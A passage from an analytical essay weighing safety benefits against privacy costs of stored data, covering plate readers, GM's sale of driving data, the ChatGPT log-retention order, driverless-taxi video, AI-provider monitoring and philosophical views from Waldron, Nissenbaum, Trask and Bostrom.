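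Police can check plates against a hotlist without storing the ones that don't match. New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate reading within three minutes unless it leads to a match or an arrest. Police there can still spot a car they already know is stolen, but they can't look up which cars passed a house before a kidnapping. Deletion wouldn't prevent every new use, because officials can add names to the hotlist. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, 2026) raises this concern.

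### General Motors and the insurers

General Motors (GM) marketed its Smart Driver feature as a safety tool that would encourage people to wear seat belts and drive better, according to CorvetteBlogger's *FTC Issues Final Order Banning GM and OnStar from Selling Driver Data* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that GM told drivers the data was for assessing their own habits, WSB-TV reported. GM sold it to data brokers, who resold it to insurers.

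The New York Times exposed the trade in driving data in March 2024. One driver it interviewed had his insurance premium rise by 21%. He asked a data broker for his file, which ran to more than 250 pages and listed 640 trips by him and his wife, including each instance of hard braking or speeding. An insurer could argue that careless drivers should pay more, and careful drivers might benefit. But a driver who doesn't know about the record can't correct it or explain that he braked hard to avoid a child.

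GM shut Smart Driver down within weeks. The FTC's order became final on 14 January 2026, almost two years after the newspaper's report. It bans GM for five years from giving consumer reporting agencies location or driving data, even if a customer agrees (Hetzner, 2025, *Caught secretly selling car owners' driving data*). GM generally needs express consent for other uses, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Drivers who want a discount can still send their data directly to an insurer, the FTC notes. Insurers therefore lose access only to data from drivers who don't volunteer it.

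### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

OpenAI told users that it would normally erase deleted conversations within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to stop erasing them. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and it and other publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete the evidence. The order covered most consumer chats but exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and business customers with zero data retention.

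OpenAI fought the order and lost, but the duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The logs it had already set aside remained. The publishers then wanted to search a sample of 20 million older conversations. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. The magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

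The publishers had a fair argument, since a company could otherwise destroy evidence against itself by following its own deletion schedule. But someone who told ChatGPT about an illness in April 2025 and deleted the chat had no part in the lawsuit and no practical way to object.

### Which barriers held

| Barrier | Where it failed | Where it held |
|---|---|---|
| A promise in a policy or speech | TraceTogether in 2020, General Motors, Flock's search filters | Luca's operator, which says it routinely refused police |
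| A statute | The Mainz case, on the commissioner's reading | TraceTogether after February 2021, on thin evidence |
| Deletion | ChatGPT logs, once a court suspended it | TraceTogether in 2024, apart from one case |
| No usable data | None of these cases | Corona-Warn-App, customers exempt from the ChatGPT order |

Promises were the least reliable protection, though not always because someone lied. Balakrishnan seems to have made his promise without checking the law, and OpenAI wanted to keep its promise but couldn't.

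Statutes protected people better when they named the permitted exceptions and punished officials who went beyond them, as Singapore's did. The German rule was worded more strictly, but it protected people less than its wording suggests because prosecutors decided for themselves what it allowed.

Google provides another example of the strongest barrier, which is having no central record to search. It received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020, but later moved users' location histories from its servers to their phones. Police lost a tool they had used to solve crimes, including the robbery in *Chatrie*. This kind of design usually blocks useful searches as well as harmful ones, and a later software update could reverse Google's change.

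Five cases can't show how often function creep happens. Journalists report on misused data but rarely on databases that were deleted on time, so the list makes all four barriers look weaker than they are. Some failures also stay hidden. In an answer published by the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament, the Bavarian government said that its police forces knew of no cases involving Luca, but that a full search of their files would take too much work. The ranking of the barriers is more reliable than any failure rate, because the reporting bias affects all of them, though perhaps not equally.

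### How data becomes power

**State access through a few companies.** A government that wants to follow people across a country can use an existing camera network much more easily than it can build its own, and Flock's network has well over 100,000 cameras. The evidence is strongest for this route of the three, since ICE obtained thousands of searches without a contract or, in general, a warrant. The evidence is weaker for AI companies, since OpenAI gets very few government requests for users' content for a service with about a billion users. Concentration can also protect people, because one company can refuse everyone at once. Waymo says it resists police requests that lack a legal basis, and Google's change closed off geofence searches of its records for every police force in the country. But Flock's customers are thousands of separate departments, so an outside agency needs only one cooperative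 officer to get a search.

A company that collects data for safety may end up with data its competitors can't buy, which could give it a commercial advantage. Selling the data seems to bring in little money. Two US senators reported in 2024 that a data broker had paid Honda about 26 cents per car and Hyundai about 61 cents. Keeping the data to build a better product could be worth far more, but a large archive doesn't guarantee a lead. Tesla had many more cars collecting video than Waymo, but Waymo opened a driverless service years earlier. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much an exclusive archive of street video or attempts to misuse AI systems is worth to its owner.

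Forcing companies to share their archives would help competitors, but it would also give more people the chance to find new uses for the data. Lists of hashes avoid some of this conflict, because companies can share them without sharing their users' messages. AI companies could similarly share descriptions of attacks without including customers' prompts.

A provider that monitors its users can close an account on evidence the user never sees. Google refused to restore the account of the father whom police had cleared. It is hard to tell how common such mistakes are. Users appealed only about 3.5% of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026. Many of those who didn't appeal were probably spammers who knew why they had been banned, but some may have been innocent people who gave up. A provider's power over its users also depends on how easily they can switch. Someone banned from one chatbot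 can use another, but a hospital that has built its records system around one model can't replace it quickly. Customer-held keys let the hospital see the evidence, but the provider still decides whether to suspend the hospital's account.

### When nobody is watching

Less monitoring also gives power to people, some of whom are dangerous. A criminal with a stolen login can use a capable model to attack a hospital, and the patients have no say in this, just as pedestrians have no say in being filmed. Anthropic learned from searching its stored transcripts that victims may not notice. Secrecy also helps powerful insiders. If an AI company kept no records of how its staff used its strongest models, an employee could misuse them with little risk of discovery.

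This reply is a strong argument against having no monitoring at all, but a weaker defence of large archives about bystanders, because watching the people who use a powerful system usually requires much less data than watching everyone it can record. Flock stores records of both groups. Its software logs each search an officer makes, which is how the searches for ICE came to light, and the same logs recorded officers typing "LOL". Singapore likewise promised to log every officer who opened contact-tracing data. A city could delete its plate readings within minutes and keep its search logs for years, which would make it harder to track drivers and easier to catch police officers who try to.

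## The cases compared

The table compares the seven cases on the five questions. "No figure" means nobody appears to have published one, and "none known" means there may still be some that nobody has discovered.

| Case | Measured gain | Does the gain need storage? | Wrong flags | Other uses or exposure | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | About 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Not for live driving; no figure for training | No figure | Police investigations | Waymo, with no fixed storage period |
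| Driver cameras | 66% fewer fatigue events from the alarm alone, about 94% with alerts to the employer; no figure for crashes | No | About a third of one built-in system's alarms in track tests | None known for gaze data | Nobody outside the car under the EU rule; employer and supplier in some fleets |
| Message scanning | No figure for children protected; 106,353 reports to German police in 2024 concerned a crime | Only for what the software flags | 48% of reports to German police concerned nothing criminal there | None known | The company, then NCMEC and police |
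| Age checks | Share of Australian under-16s with accounts fell by about a fifth; no figure for harm | No | About 28% of 20-year-olds if the limit is 18, on a simple model | Breach exposed about 70,000 ID photos | The site or its contractor |
| Chatbot conversations | No figure; over 200 police referrals in three months | Yes, for human review | No figure for chatbots; almost two-thirds of alerts in one school district | Evidence in a copyright case | The AI company, then police |
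| Business prompts | No figure | Yes, for patterns across requests, though labels might be enough | No figure | None known | The provider or the customer |
| AI agents' logs | Four break-ins found afterwards | Yes | 9.2 million transcripts flagged, four serious incidents | None known, though employers could rank staff | The employer and its suppliers |

### Why the argument works better in some cases

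The best-measured gains come from driverless taxis and driver alarms, which react at once to what they sense, although engineers trained their software on older recordings. The benefits of storing data are much less well measured, partly because police and insurers count crashes, while nobody counts the cyberattacks prevented when a provider closes an account. The lack of a figure therefore doesn't mean that storage has little benefit. Without stored transcripts, for example, Anthropic might never have learned of its models' break-ins.

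The frequency of the danger also matters. A taxi encounters pedestrians constantly, and if it brakes for one who wasn't going to cross, its passengers usually lose a second or two. Planned attacks are so rare that even a good detector may produce mostly false alarms, and each one can send police to somebody's home. Hash matching is an exception because it makes so few mistakes.

A self-driving taxi's live camera helps it avoid hitting the pedestrians it films, so filming them without their consent is easy to defend. Stored video can't protect them at that crossing, so they give up privacy mostly for other people's benefit. Almost everyone affected by age checks and message scanning is in the same position, because adults give up data to protect children. With chatbots, who benefits depends on the threat. A suicidal user is the person in danger, so they have a better claim to decide who finds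 out than a user who is threatening somebody else.

When people can refuse data collection, a company may redesign its system. Many businesses declined to use Anthropic's newest models under its storage rule, and within three months the company had announced a way for customers to hold the records themselves. A British adult can leave a website that asks for a passport, but a truck driver who covers the cab camera may lose their job. Pedestrians, and tenants whose emails an AI agent reads, can't refuse, and no company loses a sale when they object, so they need a regulator to bargain for them.

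### A city decides on 30 days of street video

Suppose driverless taxis drive 50 million miles a year in a city of a million people, and the city has to decide whether they may keep their street video for 30 days. At Waymo's crash rate, the taxis would have about 34 injury crashes a year, compared with about 189 at the human benchmark rate. The city would get this benefit whether or not it allows the storage, because the cars would still sense the road with software that already works.

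A car may save a clip whenever it detects a collision or brakes hard. For the rest of the video, the city has three options:

- **Immediate deletion:** the car deletes the video within seconds.
- **Blurred storage:** the company blurs faces and number plates, then keeps the video for 30 days.
- **Full storage:** the company keeps the original video for 30 days.

If the cameras capture 20 recognisable people per mile, full storage would mean holding about 82 million sightings at any time, or 82 for each resident. Blurring would hide most faces but not all. Buettner and colleagues' own anonymiser missed 40 of 610 number plates in their recordings. When they set it to detect even the smallest faces, it still missed 9 of 349 and made about five times as many false detections. Someone who knows a person may also recognise them by their coat or wheelchair.

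The calculation needs some further assumptions, all of them invented:

1. Training on the original video prevents 3% of the remaining injury crashes, or about one a year. Blurred video provides 90% of that benefit. Other cities make the same choice, so the company can learn from their video too.
2. Preventing an injury crash is worth $300,000.
3. The original video also helps to settle complaints and solve crimes, which is worth $50,000 a year. Blurred video is worth $30,000 for this purpose, since it can show what happened but not who did it.
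4. There is a 1% chance each year that somebody seriously misuses the original video, at an average cost of $20 per resident. That is an expected cost of 20 cents each, or $200,000 in total. Blurring cuts it by 90%.

| Value per year | Immediate deletion | Blurred storage | Full storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes prevented | $0 | $270,000 | $300,000 |
| Complaints and crimes | $0 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
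| Expected misuse | $0 | −$20,000 | −$200,000 |
| **Net benefit** | **$0** | **$280,000** | **$150,000** |

Blurred storage comes out ahead, and it would still do so if the expected cost of misuse were anywhere from about 6 cents to $3 per resident. Full storage would be better below that range, and immediate deletion would be better above it.

The answer depends much more on how many crashes the unblurred faces prevent. In the table, they prevent one extra injury crash every ten years. If they prevented one about every two years, full storage would be the better choice. That is a small change for a fleet with 34 injury crashes a year. The published experiments, such as *Zenseact Open Dataset*, can't rule out an effect of that size, because they didn't test whether software could predict that a pedestrian was about to cross.

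Immediate deletion would be the best option if the archive had almost no benefit, which could happen if new video did not improve the software and the company refused to release it. *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall* (Phoenix Focal, 2026) describes police records in which officers repeatedly asked Waymo for video of hit-and-run crashes and never received it. Waymo generally requires a warrant or court order. Of the 88 Waymo crashes reported to police in the Phoenix area from September 2020 to December 2024, 43 were hit-and-runs. These crashes do little to justify a 30-day archive, because hitting a taxi would normally trigger a clip anyway, but they do support clear city rules on who can obtain a clip and how quickly.

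British guidance has a similar default. *In use monitoring of AVs Data Privacy*, from the transport research organisation TRL, recommends that automated vehicles anonymise outside sensor data on collection where possible. Otherwise, operators must show that their need for the data is justified, necessary and proportionate. The city could use this rule while the value of unblurred faces is unknown. The taxi company would then have a reason to run the missing experiment, since it would need the result to get permission for full storage.

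### Whether to weigh privacy at all

An average cost of $20 doesn't show how unevenly the harm could fall. Most residents might lose nothing, while a woman hiding from a violent former husband could be killed if he got hold of the video. The calculation also converts injuries and privacy into dollars as though they were easy to compare. Sanchez (2011), a writer on privacy, objects that people who talk of "balance" assume a common measure for such different things and obscure the fact that nobody has found one.

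The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known objections to this kind of weighing in his 2003 article *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance*. Rights are supposed to hold against some calculations of what would benefit everyone, so a new danger doesn't automatically justify limiting them. The people who lose liberty are often not the people who gain security. Giving the state more power can also make people less safe from the state. A government may restrict liberty to show that it is doing something, whether or not anyone becomes safer.

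Several of the cases support Waldron's practical objections. The father whom Google reported lost his account for the sake of other people's children. Companies and governments have often asked for more data without measuring whether anyone became safer, as the many missing figures in the first table show. But evidence about crashes or false alarms cannot settle whether a right should be weighed against benefits and harms at all.

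In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron (2009) takes up one of the strongest replies when he considers whether people need security before they can enjoy any rights at all. He says his earlier article didn't explicitly address this point. If they do need it, protecting a woman from a man who threatens to kill her also protects her freedom to speak, travel and work. This reply is strongest where a measure demonstrably protects people, so it supports a live pedestrian sensor much better than an archive with no measured benefit.

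A city also can't avoid the choice. If it bans the archive because residents have a right not to be recorded, it still accepts whatever extra crashes follow. Wittes (2016), in *Against A Crude Balance*, observes that the balance metaphor survives even in attempts to reject it. Macdonald (2009), in *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy*, distinguishes the claim that security and liberty trade off from the image of a pair of scales, and finds both flawed. The city's options show why the trade-off claim can mislead. On the assumptions above, blurring gives up a tenth of the crash benefit and removes nine-tenths of the expected misuse, so a gain in one value doesn't require an equal loss in the other.

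### Privacy as appropriate flow

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Privacy in Context* (2010) that people care most that information "flows appropriately", not simply that it is restricted. Under her theory, contextual integrity, whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms it passes. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but telling the patient's employer the same thing would break the norms of medicine.

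Nissenbaum's theory explains many of the complaints about later uses of safety data. General Motors' customers knew that their cars recorded how they drove, but not that insurers would see the records. Singaporeans gave contact tracers data that police could then demand. The theory also explains how pedestrians can have a privacy interest on a public street. They expect a passing driver to see them, but not to keep a record that strangers can search. A city that followed Nissenbaum would spend less time putting a price on each sighting and more time deciding who could obtain the video and for what purpose.

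Norms can be a poor guide, however. New technology often arrives before people have agreed on norms for it, and nobody has settled what an AI agent may do with an email from somebody who never used the agent. Old norms can also be harmful. People long treated violence at home as a private family matter, which protected abusers. Nissenbaum judges norms by whether they are fair and serve the purposes of the setting, such as healing in medicine. But in a hard case, this test still requires weighing the harms. In message scanning, for example, confidentiality is part of the purpose of a private message, but a child in one of the abuse images has an overwhelming interest in having that confidentiality broken.

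### How far design can reduce the conflict

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) is about how to enforce the right information flow, and leaves the choice of that flow to others. Its example of good design is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. Most systems reveal far more than they need to. A driving licence shows a name and address to a doorman who only needs to know that the holder is old enough, and a surveillance video shows everyone in the street as well as the suspect. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. They also identify two other problems. People lose control of data once someone else has a copy, and anyone appointed to oversee its use could also misuse it.

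They divide the solution into five parts, which can serve as a checklist for the systems that let businesses hold their own AI prompts:

- **Input privacy** means processing data without seeing it. The provider's software can still read the prompts, but in the strictest settings its staff can't.
- **Output privacy** means that the result doesn't reveal more than intended. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert.
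- **Input verification** means confirming where the data came from. A customer who is misusing the model has a reason to alter the record, so the provider needs some way to detect changes.
- **Output verification** means confirming that the software did what it was supposed to do. By early September neither company had published an independent audit.
- **Flow governance** means control over who can change the rules. Customers may hold the keys, but the provider writes the software updates.

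The seven cases bear more directly on this proposal than on the other three positions, and they mostly support it. European cars can warn a distracted driver and delete the data at once, and a website can check a user's age without seeing a passport. But safety and privacy still conflict in some cases. An app that kept no central list of contacts couldn't show health officials whom to phone, and San Francisco police couldn't identify a burglar from video that Waymo had deleted. Finding new abuse images still requires a person to look at some innocent private photographs.

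Trask and colleagues raise the best objection themselves, which is that a system can enforce an information flow perfectly and still be harmful, so one must always ask who the flow is "ideal" for. For example, an employer that holds its own encryption keys protects its secrets from an AI company, but its staff may have less privacy from their boss.

### Dangers that could justify watching everyone

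Privacy features could make very extensive surveillance easier to accept. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the feeds and sends anything suspicious to an officer. The system blurs intimate body parts, can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and monitors the officers for abuse. It would still record nearly everything anybody did, despite including several of the protections that privacy advocates ask for.

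Bostrom considers such a system because someone may discover an easy way to cause mass destruction. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the materials would be hopeless, and punishment wouldn't deter people who were willing to die. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, governments would have to catch nearly all of them beforehand, which might require watching everyone.

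Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology exists, and deliberately says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general defence against such technologies would require.

Even then, false alarms would be a serious problem. If one person in a million is a plotter, a city of 10 million has ten. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag nine plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This detector would flag about 1,100 for each plotter it caught. A defender could reply that most flags would lead only to a call from an officer, and that saving a city would justify 10,000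 unnecessary calls.

A stronger objection is that the panopticon could itself cause a catastrophe. A government that could see every meeting could stop any opposition before it formed, and its citizens might never be able to remove it. Supporters would have to show that this risk was smaller than the risk the system prevented, and Bostrom's paper doesn't include that comparison.

None of the seven cases involves a threat to civilisation, so they can't show whether Bostrom is right. His argument also doesn't support keeping street video to train taxis or storing tenants' emails, because the possible harm is so much smaller. The closest case is monitoring AI prompts for attempts to develop biological weapons. It resembles a more targeted measure that Bostrom also discusses, in which a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines. Both involve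 monitoring only the users of a dangerous tool, and both work only while people have to go through the provider. If anyone could run an equally dangerous model on their own computer, the provider's monitoring would miss them, and the case for wider surveillance would become stronger.
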